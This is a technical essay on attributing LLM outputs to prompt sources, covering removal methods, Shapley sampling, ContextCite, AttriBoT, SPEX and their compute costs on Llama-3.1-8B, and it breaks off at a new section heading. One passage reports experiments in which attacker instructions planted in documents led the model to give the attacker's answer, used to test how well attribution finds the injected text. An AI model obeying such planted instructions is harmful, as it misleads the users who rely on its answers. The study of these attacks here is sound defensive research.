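# Explaining the outputs of large transformer language models at scale: what an attribution method must satisfy

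## What does it mean to attribute a large language model's output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. The network's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell by reading them why a given prompt led to a given answer. One way to start finding out is to use an attribution method, which scores how much each part of the input, or each internal part of the network, contributed to one chosen output.

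Attributing a large language model's output means splitting a single prediction into contributions, with one number for each part. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they treat as a property of a whole model, and from explanation, which is broader because it also includes examples, counterfactuals and rules.

### Targets, sources and components

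The target is the output under study. It is usually the logit of one token, which is the raw score the network gives the token before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. It can also be the log-probability of the token or of a longer span. A source is a token, sentence or passage in the input that receives an attribution score. A component is an internal part of the model that can also receive an attribution score, such as an attention head or a feed-forward neuron (both explained below).

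In a hypothetical example, a model given the prompt "Anna speaks French. Marc speaks Dutch. Anna speaks" assigns "French" a probability of about 90%, or a log-probability of about −0.1. The simplest way to score a prompt word's effect on this output is to delete the word, run the model again and subtract the new log-probability of "French" from the old one.

| Word removed | Log-probability of "French" afterwards | Score |
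|---|---|---|
| "French" | −5.3 | 5.2 |
| the last "Anna" | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| the first "Anna" | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| "Dutch" | −0.04 | −0.06 |

"French" gets the highest score because without it the answer appears nowhere in the prompt. "Dutch" gets a slightly negative score because it is a rival answer, and deleting it makes "French" a little more likely.

A different target gives different scores. To explain why the model preferred "French" to "Dutch", one could take the difference between the two logits as the target. The last "speaks" makes any language name likely, so it raises both logits and contributes little to the difference. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) recommend such contrastive targets in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* because the scores for a single token mix several factors, including grammar and meaning.

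Whole answers are harder to attribute because a language model can express one judgement in countless wordings, whereas a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. *Usable XAI* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason many older attribution methods do not carry over directly. The usual target is the log-probability of the answer the model actually gave, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also lets the user select one statement from the answer. The target is then the probability of that statement, given the prompt and the preceding part of the answer.

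Text can be "removed" in more than one way. ContextCite deletes a sentence's tokens. When Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) test their scores in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, they replace the vectors that represent the tokens with zeros, which keeps the input the same length. These two operations give the model different inputs and can produce different results. Sarpong and Commey's central claim is that every attribution method depends on some choice of this sort, and that a score means little until its user knows which choice was made. They cite Krishna and colleagues, who ran six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

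### Influence and support

In research on language models, the word "attribution" has two meanings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gave them separate names. Corroborative attribution finds a source that supports a model's claim, while contributive attribution finds a source that influenced the model to make it.

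Corroborative and contributive attributions can easily differ. Suppose a leaflet gives a dose of 5 mg for children and 50 mg for adults, and a model asked about a child answers "50 mg". No sentence in the leaflet supports this answer, so a corroborative method should return nothing. A contributive method should return the sentence about adults, because the error came from it. A sentence can also support an output without contributing to it. A model may state that Paris is the capital of France from what it learned in training, while the prompt also contains a sentence saying so. That sentence is a good citation, but deleting it would change almost nothing about the output, so its contributive score should be close to zero.

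Attribution as defined above is contributive. It differs from the citations a chatbot prints after its sentences, which the model generates much as it generates the rest of its text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggested that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that led to it do not support it. They also found that showing a model the sentences that led to its claims made it better at checking them. Tracing an output to documents in the training data is a separate problem with its own tools, such as the library *dattri-LLM* (2026).

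### The parts of a current decoder

How the network computes its output determines whether an attribution method works and how much computing resources it needs. Llama-3.1-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights that Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions and most of its parts recur in later models. It is a decoder-only transformer, which means that the computation at each position can use only that token and the ones before it.

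Each token enters as a vector of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The vector then passes through 32 layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. A block computes an update from the vector and adds it back on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and at the end of the last layer it comes to

final vector = embedding + 32 attention updates + 32 feed-forward updates

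The model computes a token's logit by normalising the final vector and taking its dot product with the token's output vector. Because the final vector is a sum, we can calculate how much each block added directly to the logit, once the scale of the normalisation is fixed. This calculation, called direct logit attribution, takes about as little compute as any attribution method. However, it misses a block's effects through the input of later blocks, and Jantsch and colleagues note that this makes it less informative about early layers.

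Before each block, the model rescales the vector with RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Because of the division, the rescaled size of each contribution depends on everything else in the stream. If one head writes a very large update, every other contribution shrinks by the same factor, even though nothing else written to the stream has changed.

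An attention block moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes a query vector for the current token and compares it with a key vector for every token so far. Softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. Rotary position embeddings encode word order by rotating pairs of entries in each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, so position affects the comparison only through the distance between the two tokens. Deleting a sentence to attribute an output therefore also brings the text on either side of it closer together.

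Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads in each layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. Meta adopted this design, grouped-query attention, to speed up generation and save memory.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. In most current models it is a SwiGLU block, which computes

output = (SiLU(x · W_gate) × (x · W_up)) · W_down

where x is the normalised vector and SiLU is a smooth function that passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. In Llama-3.1-8B the two factors in the outer brackets have 14,336 entries each, and the model multiplies them entry by entry. Each product is the activation of one neuron. Products are awkward for anyone who wants to share out credit. If a gate of 3 and a value of 4 give 12, there is no obvious answer to how much of the 12 belongs to the 3, and in this case both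 numbers come from the same input.

Many of the largest open-weight models replace the single feed-forward block with a mixture of experts, a set of feed-forward blocks with a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Meta avoided this design in Llama 3 to keep training stable, so the model is "dense", meaning that every token passes through every weight matrix. Routing adds a difficulty that dense models don't have, because the router either uses an expert or skips it entirely. A small change in the input can send a token to different experts, and an ordinary gradient at the original input doesn't measure what the unused experts would have done.

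### From prompt to answer

Serving software runs a decoder in two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens together, using large matrix-by-matrix multiplications that suit a GPU well. In the second, generation, it produces one token at a time, using matrix-by-vector multiplications. *Survey and Evaluation of Converging Architecture in LLMs* (2024) calls these stages summarization and generation.

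Computing each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. Recomputing them at every step would be wasteful, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Raschka gives the size of the cache per token and layer as two (for keys and values) times the number of key/value heads, times the entries per head, times the bytes per entry. With 32 layers, 8 heads, 128 entries and 2 bytes, this comes to 131,072 bytes per token. *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (gangmuk, 2025) gives the same figure for the earlier Llama 3 8B. A prompt of 8,192 tokens therefore takes up 1.07 GB, and would take up four times as much without grouped-query attention.

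The cache holds only keys and values. Inference code discards the queries, attention weights and feed-forward activations as soon as the next step has used them. Text generation doesn't need them after that, but several families of attribution methods do.

We can attribute a finished answer without generating it again because all its tokens are known. The model can process the prompt and answer together, as in prefill, and return the log-probability of every answer token at once. One such run from input to output is called a forward pass, and it is the natural unit for measuring compute.

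### The families of method

Removal methods change the input and measure what happens to the target, as in the example with Anna. To save runs, many remove random groups of sources and fit a surrogate, a simple and usually linear model that predicts the effect of each removal. The surrogate's coefficients are the scores. In one ContextCite example, where Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that commercial interfaces expose neither gradients nor attention weights, so removal methods are also the methods that suit models behind such interfaces.

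Gradient methods measure how fast the target would change if the input vectors moved slightly. They compute this for all sources with a backward pass, which runs from output to input over the activations that the forward pass produced. Input-times-gradient multiplies this sensitivity by the input. Integrated Gradients averages it over many points between a neutral baseline and the real input, which requires a forward and a backward pass for each point.

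Relevance propagation also runs backwards, but uses custom rules instead of ordinary derivatives. It starts with the target's score and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same across layers. The rules have to fit the layers, so Wu and colleagues regard differences between architectures as the main obstacle for this family of methods.

Attention-based methods start from the attention weights, which the model already computes. Raw weights have a poor record as explanations, partly because they don't reflect the size of the value vectors they multiply. Later methods correct for this and combine the weights across layers.

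Learned estimators need removal runs only for a set of training examples, and afterwards predict the effects of removal from signals that take little compute to obtain. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) proposes AT2, which learns one coefficient for each attention head and scores a source by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. Weighting heads separately makes sense because they differ so much. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head put high weight on the three distances in the passage, while two others put it on words with no apparent bearing on the question. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) extends learning to internal representations and weights.

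The families of attribution methods differ widely in speed, even on short texts. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) timed several methods on film reviews with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Attention took 0.31 seconds per review, input-times-gradient 0.63 seconds and Integrated Gradients 6.45 seconds. Value Zeroing, which needs many forward passes, took 45.2 seconds.

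### A running example

Film reviews are short, and problems arise with longer texts. Suppose someone gives Llama-3.1-8B a report of 8,192 tokens, about 400 sentences, with a question at the end, and gets an answer of 512 tokens. Meta measured 3.94 characters per token on English text, so the prompt is about 32,000 characters long. This is a moderate length for the model, which accepts up to 128,000 tokens.

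| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Layers | 32 |
| Width of the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Query heads | 32 per layer, 1,024 in all |
| Key/value heads | 8 per layer |
| Entries per head | 128 |
| Feed-forward neurons | 14,336 per layer, 458,752 in all |
| Vocabulary | 128,256 tokens |
| Weights at 16 bits each | about 16 GB |
| Prompt | 8,192 tokens, about 400 sentences |
| Answer | 512 tokens |
| KV cache at the end of the answer | 1.14 GB |

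*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the layer counts and widths. The entries per head and the exact vocabulary size come from the model's configuration, reprinted in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). These dimensions give 5.64 billion weights in the feed-forward blocks, 1.34 billion in the attention blocks, and 1.05 billion in the two tables that map tokens to vectors and back, for a total of 8.03 billion. In the 16-bit format used in Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, each weight takes 2 bytes, so the weights take up 16.06 GB.

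This model is small and rather old by late 2026, but it is still a fair test case. Researchers continue to try new attribution methods on it, and a method that needs too much compute here will hardly be practical on a model fifty times the size. Scoring every prompt token against every answer token would produce 4.2 million numbers, while scoring each prompt sentence against the whole answer would produce 400.

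A method that is to work on a case like this one, and on the larger models in actual use, faces seven demands:

- Few passes: the number of runs should not grow in step with the 400 sentences, let alone the 8,192 tokens.
- Memory close to plain inference: here, 16 GB of weights and about 1 GB of cache.
- Compatibility with fast kernels, the GPU code that computes attention in blocks and never stores the full matrix of attention weights.
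- Coverage of every layer type, including RMSNorm, rotary positions, grouped-query attention, SwiGLU and expert routing.
- Long outputs: a span of 512 tokens, or of many thousands, should not need a separate attribution for each token.
- Internal components: the method should be able to score the 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons as well as the prompt.
- Faithfulness: the scores should match what happens to the target when someone actually changes the sources or components.

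## How many model runs does testing by removal need?

Removal is the most direct way to test whether a source influenced an answer. If a sentence led the model to its answer, removing it should make that answer less likely, and anyone who can run the model can check this. But testing can take many runs, because the simplest procedure runs the model once for every source.

### Leaving out one source at a time

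That procedure is leave-one-out. For a prompt X, an answer Y and a source i, the score is

score(i) = log p(Y | X) − log p(Y | X without source i)

The scores in the table about Anna's French were leave-one-out scores. One run gives the first term for every source, but the second term needs a separate run for each source, so n sources take n + 1 runs. The running example takes 401 runs if the sources are its 400 sentences and 8,193 if they are its 8,192 tokens. AtMan, a method that suppresses the attention scores of a source instead of deleting it, also needs a run per source.

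*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) estimates the computation in a run as two operations per weight per token. The prompt and answer together have 8,704 tokens, so one run of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 140 trillion operations. Comparing queries with keys adds roughly a seventh to that. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, a run would take about 0.4 seconds. Scoring the sentences would take a little under three minutes, and scoring the tokens would take 55 minutes.

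Three minutes is bearable for someone debugging a single answer. A service that computed sentence scores for 10,000 such answers a day would need about 19 of these GPUs running around the clock. The runs are independent, so adding GPUs shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### When the prompt repeats itself

Leave-one-out has a worse problem than the number of runs it needs, which is that it gives low scores to passages that can each produce the answer alone. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One passage in the prompt gives the date, April 22, 2025, and another, planted by an attacker, instructs the model to output the same date. If we remove either passage, the other still produces the answer, so both scores are close to zero. Ordinary documents often contain this kind of repetition.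 If a report gives its main finding in both the summary and the conclusion, both places would get a low score.

Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters using 100 long documents from the question-answering dataset MuSiQue. They inserted the same malicious instruction five times into each document and divided the text into 100-word passages. Llama-3.1-8B then gave the attacker's answer, and they used each attribution method to identify the passages responsible. Only 17% of the passages that leave-one-out selected were malicious.

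Another option is to do the opposite and run the model on each passage alone. In the same test, this reached a precision of 94%, and it took 4 seconds per document, compared with 192 for leave-one-out, because each prompt was so short. But it works only if a single passage is enough to produce the answer. For example, a model needs both "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to infer that Alice is taller than Charlie. Leave-one-out finds both sentences, but it counts the effect twice, because removing either one is enough to lose the whole answer.

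### Shapley values

The standard remedy comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team by looking at what each player adds to every possible smaller team. With sources as players, and v(R) as the value of the target when the prompt contains only the sources in R, the Shapley value of source i is

φ(i) = sum over all R without i of [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R with i) − v(R) ]

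The first bracket is the probability that exactly the sources in R come before i when all n sources arrive in random order. The second is what source i adds to R. So the Shapley value is the average change that a source makes on arrival. If a fact appears twice and either copy is enough, each copy arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Alice's and Charlie's two sentences also get half each, because whichever arrives second completes the argument.

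The formula uses v for every subset, and n sources have 2^n subsets. That means 1,048,576 runs for 20 sources and about 2.6 × 10^120 for 400, so nobody computes exact Shapley values for prompts with 400 sources.

The usual solution is to draw a few random orders and add the sources one by one in each. Each order takes n runs, so five orders would take 2,000 runs on the 400 sentences. The average run leaves out half of the sources, so it takes less compute than a full run. Wang and colleagues used five orders in the test with planted instructions, and these rough estimates reached a precision of 68%.

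TracLLM itself reduces the number of players. It splits the text into a few large groups, estimates Shapley values for the groups, discards the weakest, halves those that remain and repeats until each group is a single passage. With five random orders, finding the top five of 400 sentences takes seven rounds and at most 340 model runs. TracLLM reached 94% precision, compared with 68% for plain Shapley sampling in about the same computing time. However, running each passage alone did equally well in a hundredth of the time, so this test gives little evidence of how TracLLM performs in harder cases, where several passages jointly influence the output.

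### From enumeration to regression

Another way to avoid enumeration is to fit a linear surrogate to a sample of random removals. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this and gives more weight to samples that are close to the original input.

Lundberg and Lee showed in 2017 that one particular choice of weights makes this regression return Shapley values. Their method is KernelSHAP, and a sample in which s of the n sources are present gets the weight

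weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of size s. With 400 sources, all the subsets of size 399 together weigh 100 times as much as all the subsets of size 200, and the same goes for size 1. KernelSHAP therefore learns mostly from prompts that are almost complete or almost empty. This is awkward when runs are scarce. A prompt that lacks one random sentence out of 400 usually still has everything the model relied on, so the run tells us next to nothing.

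### Why 32 runs can be enough

ContextCite drops the weights. It is close to LIME with every sample counting equally, and its procedure on the running example would be as follows:

1. Flip a coin for each of the 400 sentences and delete those that come up tails. About 200 remain.
2. Run the model once on the shortened prompt with the original answer appended, and read off the probability p of that answer.
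3. Convert p to log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, while this quantity has no bounds and suits a linear model better. For an answer of 512 tokens p is tiny, and the result is practically the log-probability.
4. Repeat this at least 32 times with new coin flips.
5. Fit a linear model with LASSO, a regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The weights are the scores.

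Thirty-two measurements can determine 400 weights if most of the weights are zero, but not in general. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, usually only a handful of the removals changed the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more, even in long texts. In their example about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect, so the outputs fell into four clusters, one for each combination of the two being present or absent.

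Each ContextCite run is also far more informative than a leave-one-out run, because removing a random half of the sentences tests all 400 at once instead of just one. If a sentence matters, the outputs are higher in the runs that include it than in the others. Over 32 runs, the chance that a given irrelevant sentence appears in exactly the same runs is about one in four billion. Near matches are much more common, which is one reason more runs improve the scores.

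Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a known result on sparse regression that the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of sources and k is the number that matter. The length of the prompt therefore matters much less than how many parts of it the model drew on. Going from 400 sentences to 800 raises the number of runs needed by about 12%, while going from three relevant sentences to six doubles it.

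The runs are also shorter, at about 4,600 tokens each, because half the prompt is removed. Together, 32 of them process 147,000 tokens, the same number as 17 full-length runs. This would take six or seven seconds on the GPU assumed above. Leave-one-out processes 3.5 million tokens, 24 times as many. Even 256 runs, the most that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried in their main comparison, would need a third of the computation of leave-one-out. The same runs can be used for every statement in the answer, and only the regression has to be repeated.

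In that comparison, the regression with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient norms and text similarity on three datasets with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tried KernelSHAP's weights in the same regression and found that equal weights identified sentences with more influence, especially with few runs. AT2, the learned estimator based on attention, gets its training data from removals like these.

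How does a linear surrogate cope with repetition? Suppose a fact appears in several sentences and any one of them is enough to produce the answer, so that v is 1 if at least one copy is present and 0 otherwise. Then we can work out what each method gives to each copy (the last column assumes many runs and no penalty):

| Copies of the fact | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear surrogate on random halves |
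|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

The surrogate handles two copies as well as the Shapley value does. With five copies, a random half of the prompt nearly always contains at least one of the other four, so deleting a given copy rarely affects the output and that copy's weight shrinks towards the noise level. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also suspected that a linear surrogate would become inaccurate when many sources contain the same information.

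The experiments roughly fit this. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in a text, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. In the test with five copies, its precision was 72%, even though Wang and colleagues let it use 500 runs. Leave-one-out did much worse, with a precision of 17%.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that users check the linear model by holding back a few removal runs and testing whether the scores predict them. This takes perhaps ten more runs and seems well worth doing. The check can't detect when a removal changes the meaning of the remaining text. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

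### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues kept leave-one-out as the definition of a correct score and looked for ways to compute almost the same scores with less work. They call their collection of shortcuts AttriBoT. The counts below are for each shortcut on the running example. They include the 512 answer tokens, which every run has to process, but not the comparisons inside attention.

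The first shortcut is to reuse the KV cache. If we delete sentence 300, the first 299 sentences keep the keys and values they had in the original run, so the model only has to process what comes after. On average this avoids reprocessing half of the prompt. The total on the running example falls from 3.47 million tokens to 1.84 million, a factor of 1.9. Liu and colleagues calculated a theoretical factor of 2, ignoring the answer, and measured about 1.6. The scores don't change apart from rounding errors, so there is no reason not to reuse the cache.

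Coarse-to-fine search removes whole paragraphs first. Suppose the 400 sentences form 40 paragraphs of ten. We remove each paragraph in turn (40 runs), keep the four with the highest scores, and discard the rest. We then run the model on this short prompt of 40 sentences, once in full and once without each sentence (41 runs). This takes 81 runs instead of 400, and half of them are short, so the computation falls by a factor of 8.8.

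The approach assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On the HotpotQA dataset, Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between paragraph scores and these sums for Llama 3.1 70B. When a paragraph contains the same fact twice, the coarse step has an advantage because it removes both copies together, but the fine step then misses them.

The remaining shortcut is to run a smaller stand-in model. The large model has already written the answer, so the smaller one only has to compute that answer's probability with and without each sentence. A stand-in with 1 billion weights would cut the computation on the running example by a factor of 8.

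| Method on the running example | Runs | Tokens processed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain leave-one-out | 400 | 3.47 million | 1 |
| With reuse of the KV cache | 400 | 1.84 million | 1.9 |
| Coarse-to-fine search | 81 | 0.39 million | 8.8 |
| Stand-in with 1 billion weights | 401 | 3.48 million, by the small model | 8 |
| All of these together | 82 | 0.23 million, by the small model | about 120 |

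With everything combined, scoring 400 sentences would take about as much computation as three ordinary runs of Llama-3.1-8B.

AttriBoT reports a speedup of more than 300 times over exact leave-one-out on the large model, measured in GPU time on A100s, but in a rather different setting. Liu and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, with stand-ins as small as 1 billion and 0.5 billion weights. The tasks were questions about a given text, with about 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. The prompts were fairly short, averaging 1,249 tokens, 41 sentences and ten paragraphs for HotpotQA, so a coarse-to-fine search could save little. Most of the speedup must therefore come from the stand-in, which at 1 billion weights is 70 times smaller than the model it replaces. The same speedup is unlikely when starting from an 8B model.

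Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by using a statistical outlier test to find the sources with exceptionally high exact scores, then checking how highly each approximate method ranked them. With the Llama models, AttriBoT's combinations were the most accurate for a given amount of GPU time, across several orders of magnitude, ahead of ContextCite, gradient norms and sentence similarity. Qwen 72B was an exception, as plain attention weights did surprisingly well.

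This yardstick favours methods that imitate leave-one-out, so it counts a duplicated fact as irrelevant, as exact leave-one-out does. To avoid this problem, Liu and colleagues strongly recommend removing duplicates from the prompt before using AttriBoT. That works when a search engine returns the same passage twice, but it is harder when a report makes the same point in two different wordings.

### Does a stand-in explain the wrong model?

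One objection to stand-ins is that an attribution is supposed to explain why a particular model gave its answer, but all the numbers come from a different model.

Liu and colleagues found that a smaller model can stand in fairly well for a larger one. On HotpotQA, sentence scores from Llama 3.1 8B correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from the 1B model correlated at 0.88. Stand-ins from another family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse, so it helps if both models come from the same developer and learned from similar data.

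But a high correlation on HotpotQA may partly reflect the task, because each question has a few sentences needed to answer it, and any competent model will depend on them. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues also found that AttriBoT's shortcuts agreed better with the sentences that human annotators had marked as important than with the large model's own scores. At a speedup of 300 times, agreement with the annotators fell by only 10% compared with exact leave-one-out. Stand-ins seem to be good at finding what a reader would need, but they seem to lose some of what is specific to the model.

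The small stand-in model and the large model behave differently in just the cases where people most want an explanation. In the earlier example about Paris, the large model may ignore the sentence in the prompt, while a small model that recalls such facts less well relies on it. The small model would then give a high score to a sentence that had no influence on the large model's output. Likewise, if the large model misread a table, a small model may read the table differently and not make the same error.

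Liu and colleagues also tested a compromise, in which the stand-in is used only to choose a shortlist and the large model scores the sentences on it. If the shortlist has 20 of the 400 sentences, the large model needs 21 short runs, and the saving on the running example falls only from 8 to 7.7. The final scores come from the large model, but on a prompt with the other sentences removed. The method still misses any important sentence that the stand-in leaves off the shortlist. When Llama 8B was used to choose a shortlist of ten, the list included 85% of the sources with exceptional scores under the 70B model.

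On balance, the objection doesn't rule out using stand-ins to screen large numbers of ordinary answers. For a single surprising answer, I would be wary of a score computed without the model itself. Checking such a score takes only one more run of the large model, with the top-scoring sentences deleted.

### When sources act together

All the scores so far give each source a single number, but some effects come from sources in combination. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately credit "never" and "fails" with making the review positive, though only the pair has that effect and either word alone would suggest the opposite.

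To measure the interaction of two sources a and b, we need the output with both, with each alone and with neither:

interaction(a, b) = ¼ × [ v(both) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither) ]

This is zero if the effects add up, −¼ for two copies of the same fact, and +¼ for two sentences that have an effect only together. Redundancy is therefore one kind of interaction, which is why methods that give each source a single number represent it poorly.

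Testing for interactions takes many model runs because there are so many candidates. Among 400 sentences there are 79,800 pairs and 10.6 million triples, and the number of possible interactions among up to d of n sources grows like n^d. Older methods listed them all and, according to Kang and colleagues, could handle only about 20 inputs.

SPEX avoids the list by assuming that few interactions are large and that those few involve a small number of sources. It writes the output as a sum over subsets of sources, with one coefficient per subset (a Fourier transform for on/off inputs, of which the formula above is the two-source case). It then chooses the removals so that the large coefficients can be found without trying every subset:

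1. SPEX runs the model on a structured batch of 256 masks. From the outputs it can compute 256 totals, each the sum of a great many coefficients. As nearly all coefficients are close to zero, many totals contain only one large one.
2. It repeats the batch with selected sources switched from present to absent or the reverse. This flips the sign of a total or leaves it alone, depending on which sources belong to the large coefficient inside it.
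3. The pattern of flips identifies the subset. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers a message sent over a noisy line, so it can tolerate some noise in the outputs.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found and looks for more in the totals that remain.

Kang and colleagues use three such designs and a code that handles interactions of up to about five sources, so they need roughly 3 × 256 × 5 × log n runs. With a base-2 logarithm, this is about 33,000 runs for 400 sentences and 38,000 for 1,000. The number of runs grows very slowly with length, but it is high even for short inputs.

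With this many runs, SPEX predicted model outputs under random removals up to 20% better than methods without interactions. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction it found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that large interactions tend to have large parts. If three words matter as a trio, usually some of the pairs and single words within it matter too. This held for more than 80% of the subsets checked in examples from a sentiment task and a captioning task.

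Decision trees are good at finding such structure. A tree first splits on the source with the largest effect, then splits each branch on the source that matters most given the first, building up an interaction step by step. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, trains a set of gradient-boosted trees (small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it) to predict the outputs, and computes the interactions exactly from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full set. If two sources matter only together and neither has any effect by itself, splitting on either one alone does not improve the tree's predictions. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do badly on functions of this kind.

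The tenfold saving is relative to SPEX, which needed about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. In their main experiments, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n inputs. For 400 sentences, this is 6,900 to 27,700 runs, compared with 32 to 256 for ContextCite. At about 0.2 seconds for a run on half the prompt, 6,900 runs would take 23 minutes on the GPU assumed earlier.

A linear surrogate stops improving after a certain number of runs because it cannot represent interactions, while ProxySPEX kept improving and predicted outputs 15% to 25% better on average. It is probably sensible to fit the linear surrogate first, test it on held-back runs, and do the extra runs needed to model interactions only if it predicts the held-back runs badly.

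### When the model sits behind an interface

Removal methods suit commercial models that users can reach only through an interface, but they need a number to compare before and after each removal. The choice of number depends on what the service returns.

The best case is a service that accepts a prompt together with a fixed answer and returns the log-probability of each answer token. Every method above except the reuse of the KV cache then works as it does on a local model. A service that returns log-probabilities only for text it generates itself is less useful, because after a removal the model may word its answer differently, and the service then gives no probability for the original wording. One-word answers mostly avoid this problem. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it was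 true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92% of the time. SPEX, with the score of the answer "true" as its target, found a strong negative interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words are typical of the original puzzle, which suggests that the model was answering that version.

If a service returns only text, the comparison has to be between texts. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, proposed a framework for this, MExGen. It lets the model write a new answer after each removal and measures how far the new answer has moved from the original. They tried several measures:

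- the similarity of the two answers' embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning;
- BERTScore, which matches the words of one answer with the most similar words in the other;
- BARTScore, the probability that a separate language model would produce the original answer when given the new one;
- the odds, according to a model trained to judge inference, that the original answer implies the new one.

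Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities when they are available, because the resulting scores performed best under every measure used to evaluate them. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore produced the most similar scores. In a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people judged the BERTScore explanations faithful than the log-probability explanations. The survey shows only which explanations looked convincing, because respondents could not see what the model had really used.

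MExGen limits the number of runs by scoring paragraphs first and splitting only the most important ones into sentences. It can then go on to phrases and words. The rest stays in the prompt as whole paragraphs, whereas AttriBoT's search discards it. The scores can come from leave-one-out or from C-LIME, a variant of LIME that removes only a few units at a time and uses a fixed number of runs per unit. LIME by default uses thousands of runs regardless of the text's length. In the published version of the paper, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) report that 5 or 10 runs per unit can give good results.

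In the running example, scoring 40 paragraphs at five runs each takes 200 runs. Splitting the top four into sentences leaves 36 paragraphs and 40 sentences to score, which takes another 380. The total is 580 runs, compared with 2,000 for scoring all 400 sentences directly. But each run now has to generate a new answer token by token, which is much slower than checking a finished one. A commercial service would charge for about 4.7 million prompt tokens and 300,000 answer tokens to explain a single answer.

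Leave-one-out would need a fifth as many runs, and the 2024 results suggest that it ranks text nearly as well. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text, up to 20% of the tokens, and measured how much the output changed. For a small summarisation model on news articles, C-LIME scored 14.7 and leave-one-out 14.1. The gap was wider for Flan-UL2, a model with 20 billion weights that they accessed through an interface, where C-LIME scored 21.3 and leave-one-out 18.4. C-LIME removes only a few units at a time, so it will seldom delete both copies of a repeated fact and probably misses many of the repeated facts that leave-one-out misses.

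Asking the model which passages it used takes one run, but in the test with five planted instructions, Llama-3.1-8B's own citations had a precision of 22%. An open model can also stand in for a closed one and score the closed model's answer without further access to it. However, the closed model's developer has rarely released a small model from the same family, so the stand-in will usually come from a different family, and such mismatched stand-ins did worse in Liu and colleagues' tests.

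## What does a backward pass cost in time and memory?

Removal methods run the model again for every change they test. A backward pass scores all the prompt tokens together, so a prompt of 8,192 tokens takes no more passes than one of 80. However, it needs more memory, because it uses activations that inference software normally discards.

### What the software has to keep

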